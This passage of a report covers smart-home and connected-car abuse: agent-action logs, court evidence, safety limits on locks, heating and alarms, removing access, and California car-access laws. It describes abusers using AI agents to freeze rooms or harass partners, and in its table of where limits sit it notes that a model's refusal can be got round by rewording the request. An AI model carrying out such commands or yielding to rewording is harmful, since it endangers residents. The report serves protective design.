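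The standards are unfinished too. In June 2026, Apple and Google revised *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), their specification of requirements and recommendations for manufacturers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on the same problem. One of its drafts, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024), has expired. Another, *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), sets out the dangers that a standard should address and was still a draft in August 2026. One of its authors works for the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American charity.

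Even so, the public-interest technology group PITG argues in *Is it possible to have a standard that does not claim to be universal?* (2026) that the group's work describes some domestic-violence scenarios without fully building them into the design. It also notes that companies created these networks to find lost objects and added alerts only after reports of abuse. Home agents are new enough that their makers could still include notices from the start.

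An alert for smart-home devices could not work the same way as the alert for unknown trackers. An unfamiliar tag that follows someone across town is unusual, so a phone can treat its presence as a warning. A thermostat is always in the house, so a phone can't use its presence that way. The thermostat would have to report what had been done to it, perhaps by broadcasting a short message that any nearby phone could display. The message would not pass through the administrator's account, but a partner who regularly checks the resident's phone could still see it.

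### What a log entry should contain

Notices disappear, and someone who receives one at two in the morning may not remember the details. Suppose Tom has asked an agent to cool the bedroom every night, and his partner sleeps there while he is away. A useful log entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 02:10 | Shows whether changes follow a pattern |
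| Device | Bedroom thermostat | Shows whose room the change affected |
| Old state | 20°C | Shows how large the change was, and what to restore |
| New state | 14°C | Shows what the person in the room had to live with |
| Requester | Tom's account | Connects the change to a person |
| Agent | AI assistant, connected by Tom on 3 October | Separates the agent's actions from changes Tom made in the app |
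| Command or automation | Automation "Cool nights", created by the agent on 2 November at Tom's request | Shows when somebody made the decision |
| Who was told | Message on the thermostat's display at 02:10; no message to a phone | Shows whether anyone had a chance to respond |
| How to undo it | Turn the dial; pause "Cool nights" to stop it happening again | Helps the person who is cold now |

The automation field in the log links the 02:10 entry to the rule Tom asked for on 2 November. Without that field, he could truthfully say that he was asleep at the time. His partner can also see from it that turning the dial will fix only tonight.

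The log entry does not give Tom's reason, although his conversation with the agent may include it. Copying the conversation into the log would help establish his intent, but the same practice would expose a survivor who had told her own agent why she was changing the door code. It would be safer to store a reference number in the log, which a court could use to request that one conversation from the AI company, provided the company had kept it.

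The log should also record when an agent only looks something up. Spying is more common than interference in the evidence about smart homes. An agent that tells Tom what time his partner came home changes no device, so a log of changes alone would not include the lookup.

### What platforms record today

Several platforms already keep some of this information. A March 2026 update brought the Nest x Yale lock's history to Google's Home app, according to the changelog reproduced in Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Get Big Updates and Improvements*. It is unclear from the changelog whether entries in the lock's history distinguish a person using the app from an agent using the same account. An outside agent can read the home's event history, parts of which a Member may not be allowed to see.

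Home Assistant has a similar imbalance. If Tom is the administrator and his partner is an ordinary user, her agent can read only the devices he has exposed. It could tell her that the bedroom is set to 14°C, but probably couldn't find out who set it. Home Assistant also doesn't support notifications to connected AI apps, so her agent would have to keep checking for changes.

How records get deleted matters as much as who can read them. Home Assistant runs on the household's own equipment, and the administrator usually controls the machine that stores the history, and so can usually delete it. A company that runs a service can delete records on its own schedule, such as the seven-day limit that a Tesla manager cited in the San Francisco case.

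### When the log names the wrong person

A log records the account that sent a command, but not who was using it. If a couple share one login, either of them could have sent any command logged under it.

An agent adds steps at which the name of the person who gave a command can be lost from the record. Tom gives his instruction to an AI service, which identifies him by his account there. The service connects to the home platform with a login or an access token, a string of characters that lets software in without a password each time. The platform may record whoever created the token. It then passes the command to the thermostat maker, whose history might show only that the platform changed the temperature.

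Suppose Tom, his partner and one other person live together and use the same agent. The agent uses a token that Tom's partner created when she installed it, so when Tom asks for a colder bedroom, the platform logs the change under her name. She would have to explain why the record shows her turning down her own heating. The same could happen if somebody connected an agent from a tablet where she was still signed in.

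Platforms could reduce the problem by giving each agent its own identity and recording it alongside the person who gave the instruction. A log entry reading "AI assistant, on Tom's instruction" is better than one reading only "Tom" or "AI assistant". This requires the AI service to tell the platform which user gave the instruction, and the platform to trust that information. The entry could still be wrong if someone else used Tom's unlocked phone.

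### Using the record in court

*Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin* (Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to such records in court. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 19 people who help survivors use evidence or who judge it, including legal advocates, attorneys, a police officer and a judge. The researchers did not interview survivors, and the participants worked mostly in urban Wisconsin counties.

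None of the participants had seen abuse through smart-home devices come up in legal proceedings. The researchers suggest that survivors may lack evidence of this abuse, or that it may not fit Wisconsin's laws. Participants had, however, seen survivors use detailed account logs, for example from Amazon's Alexa, to show what an abuser looked at and when. One client obtained a record from her car's manufacturer showing that the abuser had set up alerts about the car's location.

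Records like these are valuable because survivors often have only a screenshot showing that someone could have watched them. A doorbell's access list can prove that a partner had access, but not that he used it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore recommend that location apps record each time a person checks someone's location, as well as who is allowed to. The log of an agent's look-ups would provide a similar record of use for a home.

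Before a court considers a record, the survivor has to authenticate it by giving the court enough reason to accept that it is what she says it is, often through her own testimony. In one case an abuser edited a text conversation and printed it out. The survivor had the genuine messages, but the judge could not tell which version was real and refused the restraining order.

The survivor must also connect the act to the abuser. Participants described abusers who said that someone had hacked their account, and lawyers who asked how many people had access to a phone. Tom's lawyer could ask how many people had access to his agent. An entry that names the agent, the account and the automation would narrow the possibilities. Other evidence might then help connect the act to Tom, such as a message in which he complains that the bedroom is too warm.

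The proof required depends on the proceeding. For a restraining order in Wisconsin, the survivor must show that her account is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Harassment can mean repeated acts that "serve no legitimate purpose". A thermostat log could be very good evidence of the repetition, but it could not rule out that Tom wanted to save money. That explanation would be less believable if the temperature dropped to 14°C only on nights when he was away.

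Survivors also have very little time to gather evidence. A restraining-order hearing usually takes place about two weeks after the petition, which is too soon to obtain records from most technology companies. Many survivors have no lawyer, and they may need some evidence before they can seek a subpoena ordering a company to hand over more. WomensLaw's *What should I do to prepare for my case if it involves digital evidence?* (2025) warns that a company may refuse to release records without a subpoena. A log that survivors can open and save themselves gives them evidence without one.

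The record should also be short and readable. One participant had heard judges say that they might look at the evidence if they had a whole morning, but they had only 30 minutes. Others described courtrooms that could not play a CD or connect to a client's iPhone. A one-page summary of the six nights when the bedroom fell to 14°C would probably help more than thousands of lines of device data, as long as the full record was available if someone challenged the summary.

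Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they built Sherloc, a tool for documenting abuse that technology consultants use while they check a survivor's devices and accounts. For *Trauma-Informed Digital Evidence Collection* (2026), they collected feedback from 19 legal support providers and 12 judges, then tried the tool in three consultations. They recommend making evidence easy to interpret, even if that makes it less technically sophisticated, and they plan to remove details that don't strengthen it. Three consultations are too few to show whether Sherloc's reports succeed in court.

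Many existing apps for survivors store evidence, but survivors have to find that evidence themselves. Three of these apps became unusable during the project. This is a good reason to build the record of agent actions into the platform, although a platform can also close or change its rules.

### When a notice puts someone in danger

Notifying every resident of a change could endanger a survivor who made it. If she turns off a camera before packing a bag, her partner could learn from the notification that she is leaving. eSafety warns that an abusive person may behave worse if they learn that someone is seeking help. Alshehri and colleagues argue that technology should help victims gather evidence and plan an escape without the abuser noticing.

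A system could skip notifications for changes that only reduce what others can learn about the person making them. A resident could then stop sharing her phone's location without alerting a co-resident, but she would be notified if he added a camera or connected an agent. Genesis's silent location switch already works this way, though someone who checks regularly will still notice the change.

The rule gives no clear answer when one resident removes another's access, because the system can't tell which of them is the victim. It can't safely announce every removal or hide every removal. (How a survivor can remove someone's access is a subject for a later section.)

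A record of look-ups could also expose her own questions, such as who can view the doorbell camera. To avoid this, the system could record when somebody views a camera, a location or a door's history, but not when somebody reads the list of people with access. She could then check his access without the system recording it, but it would still record him asking when she came home. It would also record her using the door history to find out whether he was back.

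### A log is also a record of people's lives

A complete log would show when people slept, who was home and how often they got up at night. An abusive partner could use it to monitor someone very closely. In discussing their own proposal, Stephenson and colleagues warn that detailed logs must not become another means of surveillance.

A log of agent actions can be much narrower than a home's full event history. It needs to show that an agent locked the front door at 23:00, but not that someone opened it by hand at 08:40. Limiting the log to the changes in the table at the start of this section would remove most of the harmless detail, though even a heating command can suggest that a room was occupied.

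Giving every adult who lives in the home the same view of the agent's record would take away the administrator's advantage. Tom's partner could see his commands without asking him. But if the abusive person is an ordinary member with little access, equal visibility would give him more information than he has now.

Deleting log entries quickly limits what an abuser can learn from them, but it also destroys evidence. Keeping entries for seven days was not long enough for the police in the San Francisco case. Ninety days would cover the two weeks before a restraining-order hearing and a good deal of what came earlier. It would not have helped one survivor in Wisconsin, whose partner had spied on her through cameras at home, because she had left the house almost a year earlier. She had only her own testimony.

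The platform could let people export a copy of the record before it expires, though people often don't realise at the time that they will need evidence. The copy would carry a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This might have helped in the case of the edited text messages, because the court could have checked which version was genuine. The signature would not prove that Tom gave the command, or that the entry was correct when the system wrote it. People can also fake platform logs, as Stephenson and colleagues point out.

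The person also needs somewhere safe to keep the file. Some abusers demand a survivor's phone and delete things from it, or retaliate when they notice someone saving evidence. Exporting the file should therefore not notify the rest of the household. Leaving a copy with a friend is safer, but the friend may have to testify about how they looked after it.

### Alerts that people ignore or switch off

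People can get used to almost any alert. In early data from AirGuard, an Android app that looks for hidden trackers, most users who received notifications over a six-week period got only one, but some got as many as 25, or about four a week (*AirGuard*, 2022). The app's developers could not tell how many of those alerts involved real stalking.

A home system could combine repeated events into one summary. "The bedroom fell below 15°C on six nights this week" is easier to notice than six separate messages, and it shows a pattern that a tired person might miss. But the summary arrives only after the sixth night. A reasonable design would use weekly summaries only for heating and lights, and send immediate notices about cameras and locks.

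An administrator who finds the notices inconvenient may turn them off. A better design would let each person silence only their own notices. Turning off a shared notice or deleting a log entry would create a new entry that the administrator couldn't remove.

A company that runs its own service can enforce notification and record-keeping, because the administrator has no access to its servers. Enforcement is much harder with software such as Home Assistant, which the administrator can change or replace. A recording light that comes on whenever the camera has power is harder to disable, but the administrator can still buy a camera without one.

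## Safety limits on locks, heating and alarms in occupied homes

Notices and logs help only if somebody reads them in time. A few commands could injure a person before then, for example by letting a frail parent's bedroom drop to 5°C or by silencing a smoke alarm. A safety limit blocks such a command whoever sends it. Nobody has to work out whether the sender is cruel or just careless, because the danger is the same either way.

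### Getting out of the house

Many American states and cities adopt the International Building Code, often with changes. It requires exit doors to open readily from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort" (iDigHardware, *2021 International Building Code*, 2021). iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Commentary Normal Locking Arrangements* (2022) explains that people may lock the outside with a key, card, fob or code, as long as someone inside can get out without one.

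The companion code for houses has the same requirement, but only for the door that counts as the official way out. Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Means of Egress* (2024), a training presentation, warns against confusing an "egress door" with an "exterior door". A house could therefore comply even if its back door needs a key from the inside. The federal rule for manufactured homes, *24 CFR 3280.105*, is stricter and bans locks that need a key from the inside on every swinging exterior door except screen and storm doors.

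None of these rules mentions apps or agents, but they affect software indirectly. If the inside handle moves the bolt mechanically, no command can stop it from working. But some locks may have a mode that disables the inside handle, and an exit door no longer meets the requirement once someone turns that mode on through an app or an agent. This is hard to enforce because a building inspector is unlikely to be there when it happens.

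### What a remote lock can and cannot do

A typical American deadbolt has a keyhole outside and a small knob inside. A smart version adds a motor that turns the same bolt. If an agent locks it, the person inside can still turn the knob and leave, though the requester can lock the door again once she is outside.

Some locks need a key on both sides. iDigHardware's *double cylinder deadlocks residential* (2010) explains that people want them on doors with glass, because a burglar could break the glass and reach an inside knob. Makers have little reason to sell a smart version, according to Stacey on IoT, which also considers a lock with keypads on both sides. With that lock, someone might not remember the code in a fire. In an abusive home, whoever can change the code could also lock a person in.

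In *Dual chamber locks*, Larry asked a smart-home forum where to buy an automated lock of this kind. He was told that American fire codes rule them out where people sleep, but that some smart models exist in Australia and South America. A forum post is weak evidence about the market, but it suggests that availability depends on the country.

Guidance from the City of Salina, Kansas, warns that grilles, bars and steel shutters can make a bedroom's escape window useless unless someone inside can release them without a key. An agent that can close a motorised shutter could therefore block an exit that a rule about doors would not cover.

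Some people, such as small children or those with very weak hands, also can't use an ordinary inside knob. Others can but are afraid to, perhaps because opening the door sends an alert to a partner's phone. No limit on locks would free people who stay inside out of fear.

This makes it unlikely that someone could confine an able-bodied adult using only a typical American smart lock, and Stephenson and colleagues found no such case. But a caseworker who hears "he locked me in from his phone" should ask what is on the inside of the door before ruling it out.

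### Heat and cold

The World Health Organization strongly recommends keeping homes warm enough to protect health. Its guidelines give 18°C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population during the cold season in countries with temperate or colder climates. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need warmer homes. The guidelines also recommend protecting people from excessive indoor heat but give no maximum temperature.

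CodeBlue's *How Cold Is Too Cold?* (2022) argues that there is little direct evidence for 18°C as the minimum, and that humidity may matter more. New Zealand's Healthy Homes Guarantee Act nevertheless uses 18°C as a threshold. This housing standard doesn't stop a thermostat from accepting a lower setting.

18°C would be too high as a hard minimum for commands. Many people like a cooler bedroom, and a household trying to save money would run into the limit every night. A range of 16–30°C seems more workable. It is an engineering choice and not a medical threshold, but it would have blocked the jumps to about 38°C that women at the San Rafael shelter described.

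The limit has to cover turning the heating or cooling off, as well as the temperature setting. Otherwise, someone could turn off the heating in January or the air conditioning during a heatwave. The heating should come back on when an occupied room falls to 16°C, and the system should block remote commands to turn off the cooling while the room is above 30°C.

### Alarms, engines and power

Sun and colleagues include disabling carbon monoxide detectors among their harmful smart-home requests. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so the alarm may be the only warning. Many alarms have a button that quiets them for a few minutes, which is useful after burning toast. Someone who presses the button is in the house and can look for the cause, but someone using an app may be in another city. It is therefore reasonable to let the app report an alarm but not silence it.

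The clearest existing limit on remote commands applies to garage doors. *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018), a binding rule from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, covers accessories that connect a door to the internet. Before a door closes by remote command with nobody supervising, an alarm must sound and a light must flash for at least five seconds. Pressing the wall button during this warning cancels the command, and pressing it once the door is closing stops the door.

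If the door hits something and reverses, the system may try once more. After a second failure, it must stop accepting unattended commands until someone uses an ordinary control, such as the wall button, a handheld remote or a keypad. The app that sent the failed commands can't reset the system. These requirements apply whether a person with a phone or an agent sends the commands.

The regulator wrote the rule to stop garage doors from trapping people, especially children. It would not prevent exhaust poisoning, because a remote command could still close the door while a car's engine was running inside, as long as nobody pressed the button during the warning.

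Cars themselves need a limit to prevent cases like that of the husband who repeatedly started a Lexus in the garage at night. A car with a combustion engine could block remote starting unless there is good evidence that it is outdoors. An open garage door isn't enough, because exhaust can still drift into the house. A satellite position may not distinguish a garage from the driveway beside it, so the car could ask drivers when they park whether it is indoors or outdoors, and treat no answer as "indoors". Drivers who forget to answer would sometimes find the car cold in the morning. Battery-electric cars would not need this limit because they produce no exhaust.

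A smart plug can cut the power to a breathing machine, or to the router that a home phone needs to call an ambulance. A remote command should not be able to turn off either device. Any resident should be able to protect a plug by pressing a button on it, because otherwise the administrator would decide whose equipment counts as medical.

A limit on commands can't keep equipment running in a real power cut, so someone who depends on a machine needs a backup battery. Agents are not yet good at dealing with failures like this. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 test cases covering power failures, internet outages, threats to life and other problems, and checked each one by hand. On the 25 cases for which they reported results, the best of six models scored 48.6% on F1, a measure that falls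 when a system misses necessary actions or adds wrong ones.

### Three limits on three nights

Three of these limits can be written as plain rules:

1. If a command could stop someone inside from opening an exit by hand, then block it.
2. If anyone may be in a room, and a remote command or automation would take it below 16°C or above 30°C, then stop at the limit.
3. If a remote command would silence or disable a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, then block it.

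Suppose a man is away for work and his partner is asleep at home. The table shows how the rules would apply on an ordinary night, in a fire, and when the system wrongly reports that the house is empty.

| Limit | Normal night | Fire at 3 a.m. | Wrong "nobody home" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | His agent locks the front door. The inside knob still works, so the system allows it. | She turns the knob and leaves. | He asks for a holiday mode that disables the inside knob. The system blocks it. |
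| Temperature | A request for 18°C goes through. A request for 14°C stops at 16°C, and the agent tells him so. | The fire heats the room past 30°C. No command caused this, so the limit does nothing. | The room may fall far below 16°C, unless the system treats doubt as "occupied". |
| Alarm | Nothing happens. | He gets an alert, assumes it is a mistake and tries to silence it. The alarm keeps sounding. | He is sure that nobody is there. The alarm still keeps sounding. |

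The exit and alarm limits work even when the occupancy reading is wrong, because they don't depend on who is home. They cause little inconvenience, since few people need to disable an inside knob or silence an alarm remotely. The temperature limit depends on occupancy because an empty house can safely be much colder.

The fire also shows that the limits can conflict. Once the room is above 30°C, the temperature limit would block a remote command to turn off the air conditioning, even though its fan might be spreading smoke. The temperature limit should therefore not apply while a smoke alarm is sounding.

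### When the system reports an empty house

A system can easily miss someone who is home. If it detects people by their phones, it will miss a child or a live-in nanny whose phone nobody registered, or a woman whose battery has died. If it detects movement, it may miss someone asleep. The requester may also be mistaken or lying when he tells the agent that the house is empty.

It makes sense for a heating system to treat a house as occupied when it is unsure whether anyone is there. Nobody knows how often a "nobody home" reading is wrong in most homes, but if it is wrong two times in 100, a system that keeps all 100 houses at 16°C heats 98 empty ones to protect the people in two. This is worthwhile if leaving someone in a dangerously cold house does more than 49 times as much harm as heating an empty one. Heating a house for a single winter night might cost a few dollars, while severe cold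 could put a baby or a frail person in hospital.

A 16°C minimum is harder to justify for a holiday home that stands empty all winter. The owner might want 8°C, just enough to stop the pipes from freezing, and months at 16°C would waste a lot of energy.

A compromise could be modelled on the garage-door rule. Before the heating drops below the limit, the thermostat could sound a tone for several minutes, and anyone could cancel the change by touching it. Someone asleep or deaf could miss the tone, so touching the thermostat later should also bring the heating back. This would let the owner of the holiday home set 8°C while giving anyone the system had failed to detect a way to restore the heating.

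### Where to put a limit

A company could build a safety limit into the device, the hub that connects the devices, or the tool it gives the agent. It could also rely on the model to refuse.

| Place | What it can block | How a requester could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Dangerous commands from any app, agent or automation | Replace the device |
| Hub | Commands that pass through the hub | Use the manufacturer's own app, or change the hub's software |
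| Agent's tool | That agent's commands | Use another agent, or an app |
| Model's judgement | Requests that the model recognises as dangerous | Reword the request, or use another model |

The device is the best place for a simple limit, such as a temperature range, because every command has to reach it. But a thermostat may be unable to detect who is in the next room. A hub can combine data from phones, motion sensors and door sensors, so it can better detect whether the house is empty. If the hub stops responding, the thermostat should apply the limits for an occupied home.

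*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) shows why software outside the model should enforce the allowed range for a device's settings. The paper tested three small language models on an imaginary home with four devices. When asked to set a light to 150% brightness, the smallest model put 150 in the command. None of the three produced a correct command for "good night, secure the front door". The largest wrote one command to unlock the door and another to lock it.

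In their own system, the model can choose only from the rooms, devices and actions that exist in the home. The software refuses a command if the value is outside the device's range or the model's confidence is too low. On a test that changed the home and its description, the model was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a small model trained on the same kind of task. But when someone asked for "a bit warmer" than 21°C, it chose 26°C. This was within the thermostat's range of 16–30°C, so a range check can stop a dangerous value but doesn't ensure a sensible one.

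A hub can also check whether a command is out of date. *HearthNet* (2026) describes a home system in which every command that changes a device must match the home's current state and an explicit policy. If an agent decided to turn off the heating while the house was empty, the system could reject the command because someone had since come home.

*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) recommends stronger confirmation for riskier commands, with lighting and air conditioning near the bottom of the risk scale and door locks near the top. This is sensible for most commands, but turning off the cooling in a heatwave can be more dangerous than locking a door that opens by hand. Stronger confirmation also has the same weakness as a PIN, because the person who gives the command may also be the one who confirms it.

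Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez restricted the tools they gave an agent in a real Home Assistant system. They wrote the tools by hand, issued a temporary token that an authorised user could cancel at any time, and gave the agent no access to the operating system or network settings. When they asked it to access these, it tried the tools it had and failed. These restrictions mostly protect the computer. The researchers also left critical devices out of the system, which would do more to protect other people in the home, provided that the person instructing the agent could not add the devices later.

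### Tests of safety rules and models' judgement

A rule can work in a simulation where nobody uses the devices and fail once people do. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, tested ten safety rules in a simulated room, using real weather records from 2018 to 2023. One rule required the temperature to stay between 16°C and 32°C while people were home or asleep, and another required the window to be closed while they were away. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model playing a resident decided what to do with the heater, window and other devices.

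The home broke only four of the ten rules without the simulated residents, and it broke those rarely. Violations of every rule became more common when the residents were added. The rules on temperature, humidity and the window were among the most vulnerable.

This is good evidence that a rule needs testing with people in the home, but weak evidence about how often real people would break it. The models were small and are now old. One sample answer the researchers gave them describes the same room as both 0°C and 16°C, so some of the violations may be model errors. The simulated residents were also trying to make the room comfortable, whereas a test for abuse would need a resident who was trying to make it unbearable for someone else.

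The test also included a rule that turns on the air conditioning whenever people are home and the room is too hot. In a fire, this rule would start the air conditioning in a burning room. A designer could avoid such mistakes by testing every new rule against a few emergency scenarios as well as ordinary days.

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could notice that something was wrong in a home without anyone pointing it out. Half of its 4,400 examples were normal, and the rest included safety hazards and devices whose state didn't fit who was home. Some examples showed every device at one moment, and others showed a sequence of events.

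| | One moment | Sequence of events |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 score | 79.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 67.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Normal examples that model flagged | 29.7% | 78.2% |
| Problems GPT-5 found | 68.9% | 48.8% |
| Normal examples GPT-5 flagged | 5.5% | 22.2% |

The model that scored highest on sequences wrongly flagged more than three quarters of the normal ones, which would make its warnings almost useless. GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers generated some of the examples with GPT-5 and created the problems by editing normal records, so real hazards could be easier or harder to spot.

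*PromptShield Home* tested models that watch or listen to a home. In 17 of its 19 scenarios, the system had to act, block an action or ask the user. Only three of the 17 required action, and one of those was a real fall, which all nine set-ups that used a model missed. A system that never did anything would have been right in 14 of the 17, or 82%, so overall accuracy can be misleading.

For comparison, the researchers wrote down what a simple detector would do in each scene. It would have acted in all 17, so it would have caught the fall but also mistaken a yoga pose for a fall. The other two scenarios were still images, one of an empty room and one of an occupied one. The main results leave both out, so those results don't show how often a model would mistake an occupied house for an empty one.

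The researchers suggest using a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. The same arrangement would be risky for smoke alarms, because a model that mistook a fire for burnt toast could silence a real warning. A model could reasonably give the requester more information, such as which room the smoke is in, but the alarm should keep sounding.

### Objections from owners, carers and parents

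These limits apply only to remote commands and automations. Someone who wants to sleep at 14°C can still turn the dial, and will feel the cold themselves. Owners might object that they should be free to choose the temperature of a house they pay for, but they already accept other limits that protect whoever is inside, including the rules on exit doors and garage doors.

The limit would be a real loss for some residents. A person who can't reach the dial because of a disability may depend on voice control and may want a colder room than the limit allows. The thermostat could accept a lower temperature from someone speaking in that room, but only if the system can tell that the voice isn't coming from a phone or a recording, since an abuser could use either to get around the limit.

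Dementia care is a harder case, because an inside knob that always works also lets a confused person walk out at night. But the Alzheimer's Society advises carers never to lock someone in alone, and remote locking is most tempting when the carer is away. The exit limit would block remote locking but still allow an alert when the door opens. A live-in carer who wants a lock that the person can't work could fit one by hand, though building rules may forbid it, and would at least be there to open the door.

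Parents also need to keep toddlers from wandering out. A doorknob cover or door chime can help without giving anyone a remote way to lock people in. The temperature limit would also prevent a child playing with a parent's phone from heating the nursery to 35°C. Parents could choose a narrower range for a baby's room, but no account should be able to widen the range remotely.

### Harassment within the safe range

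A man who switches the bedroom thermostat between 17°C and 22°C every ten minutes from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. makes 48 changes without breaking the temperature limit. He can also flash the lights, play music or watch through a camera. None of the three limits would stop him, even though his partner may not sleep at all.

A thermostat rule based on the garage-door rule could go a little further. If someone in the room turned the dial back twice in one night, the thermostat would ignore remote commands until a person used the dial to allow them again. This would not require judging anyone's motive either. However, whoever was in the room would win every argument about the heating, including a teenager who wants 25°C all night.

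It also wouldn't help with devices that have no dial, or when somebody changes the door code while his partner is out. The exit limit guarantees only that people can leave the house. Whether a woman locked out in winter can get back in depends on who controls the lock's account.

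## Removing a person's access, and what the law requires

When someone's partner has changed the door code, a lasting fix requires taking control of the lock's account and removing the partner and any agent the partner has connected. This is fairly easy for the account's administrator and much harder for anyone else. A hasty change can erase evidence or reveal a plan to leave.

### Before changing anything

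The National Network to End Domestic Violence warns in its guide to connected cars that changing a setting can provoke an abusive person and erase evidence. In a home, for example, a factory reset might delete the automation that shows who has been turning the heating down at night.

It therefore makes sense to save the evidence first. This could mean using a phone the other person can't open to photograph the list of people with access, the connected services, the automations and the device's history. If a car's doors lock by themselves, the driver can film it, preferably on a device that has never connected to the car.

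Sometimes it is safer to leave the access in place for a while. A survivor could meanwhile borrow a car for a journey she wants to keep private, and plan the removal with an advocate. Even after losing access to the app, the other person may still be able to see where she has been from toll bills, garage invoices or a shared credit card statement.

### Finding every way in

Removing one name from one app often leaves other ways to reach the same device.

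| What to look for | Where it usually appears | What people may miss |
|---|---|---|
| People with accounts | The home platform's list of members, and each device maker's own app | A car app that an ex never disconnected, even after a court gave someone else the car |
| Guests and extra drivers | The lock's guest list or the car's driver list | An ex who used the survivor's account to add themselves |
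| Codes and paired keys | The settings of the lock or car | Key cards, fobs and phones that open the door without a login |
| Linked services and agents | The platform's page of connected apps, and the settings of the AI app | An agent connected through the survivor's own account |
| Stored rules | The platform's automations, and scheduled tasks in the AI app | A rule with a harmless name |
| The mobile connection | The account with the phone company that connects the car | A family plan that shows another member where the car has been |

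An ordinary member of a home may lack permission to open several of these pages, so an empty list on her screen doesn't prove that nobody else has access.

### Why a new password may not be enough

Tom, whose agent made the bedroom colder every night, logged in to the home platform once to connect the agent. Since then it has used an access token instead of his password. Some services cancel existing tokens when a password changes, but others accept them until they expire or somebody revokes them. Home Assistant's long-lived tokens are valid for ten years.

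Once the platform has stored an automation, the automation may run without a token. Suppose Tom moves out and his partner becomes the administrator. She changes the password on the account they shared, but the bedroom still drops to 14°C at 02:10 because the "Cool nights" rule is still there. She then deletes the rule, but if the agent's token still works, Tom can use the agent from his new flat to create the rule again.

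| What she does | Tom's own app | Tom's agent | "Cool nights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the password | Stops when it next has to log in | May keep working | Keeps running |
| Removes Tom's account | Stops | Usually stops, unless it uses someone else's account | May keep running |
| Revokes the agent's token | Keeps working | Stops until Tom reconnects it | Keeps running |
| Deletes the automation | Keeps working | Can create the rule again | Stops |

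The most reliable order is to remove Tom's account, revoke every token he or his agent might be using, and then delete the rule. She should also check the bedroom the next night, in case he left a second rule or another way in. Any task still scheduled in his AI app will fail once the agent can't reach the house.

### When the other person is the administrator

An ordinary member can't take most of these steps, and between two Google Admins the outcome depends on who acts first.

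A factory reset can remove everyone from a device, but it doesn't always work. Some makers link a device to its first account to deter thieves, and the link survives a reset. Resetting a thermostat also achieves little if the victim then reconnects it to a hub the abuser controls.

A survivor can also ask the company for help. The National Network to End Domestic Violence warns that the staff who answer these calls usually have little authority, so she or her advocate may have to ask for someone more senior, perhaps more than once. Christine Dowdall, whose husband's name was on the title of the Mercedes she drove, kept asking and still did not get the help she needed. Some laws now require companies to help.

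### Laws that make companies cut access

These laws are modeled on the federal Safe Connections Act of 2022. The act requires a mobile phone company to separate a survivor's line from a contract shared with an abuser within two business days of a request, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier bill on connected devices.

Connected cars also use mobile networks, so the telecoms regulator, the FCC, considered whether the act might cover them. According to Hill (2024), its chairwoman suggested in January 2024 letters to carmakers that they "may be 'covered providers'". Thomas Kadri, a law professor who had advised on the act, found this surprising. In April the FCC (2024) proposed a formal proceeding on how it could use existing law to help survivors with connected cars. It appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

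California and New York passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 1394 has required carmakers to accept requests to end another person's access to a car since July 2025. Under *Vehicle Code section 28224*, the person asking must give the car's identification number and prove legal possession with either the title or a court order awarding them the car. The carmaker then has two business days to end the access. It can't charge a fee or require the account holder's approval.

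Dowdall's court papers would probably have met the law's requirements. In the San Francisco Tesla case, an order giving the woman exclusive use of the car would have taken priority over the joint title. The law doesn't help someone who has neither a title nor such an order. It also seems to let an abuser who holds the title remove a survivor's access.

California doesn't require the person asking to remove someone's access to prove abuse. New York also requires a statement that the person asking is a victim of domestic violence, according to the law firm Barack Ferrazzano.

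*Car Tracking Can Enable Domestic Abuse* (Johnson, 2024) describes a faster approach that Californian lawmakers considered. A competing bill, AB 3139, would have let survivors who didn't own the car cut off the other person's access first and provide evidence within seven days. If they missed the deadline, the carmaker would restore it. Jane Stoever, whose law clinic co-sponsored SB 1394, feared that people would misuse a law with no burden of proof. "I always consider how any proposed law could be used against my clients," she said. But under SB 1394, a survivor has to wait for a court before the two business days begin.

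### The delayed switch in the car

SB 1394 also required the in-car switch for turning off location sharing. The July 2026 deadline for existing cars no longer applies, because the governor signed SB 719 the day before it. GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) reproduces the new timetable:

- Cars from model year 2027 or earlier need the switch by 1 July 2027, unless it is technologically infeasible.
- Cars from model years 2028 to 2030 need it as soon as practicable after sale, with the same exception.
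- All cars covered by the law need it from model year 2031.

Carmakers had warned that they might have to stop selling cars in California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) argues that a new model takes seven to eight years to develop, and that some older cars can't get the switch through a software update. The Davis Vanguard (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of California's objection that carmakers could decide for themselves what was infeasible. The objection seems fair, since the amended text sets no test of feasibility.

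SB 719 also weakened a planned warning in the car. Cars would have had to show the people inside when someone outside had accessed the car's location, starting in 2028. Now they need only show whether location access is on, starting with model year 2031. A driver will be able to see that tracking is possible, but not whether or when her husband has checked her location.

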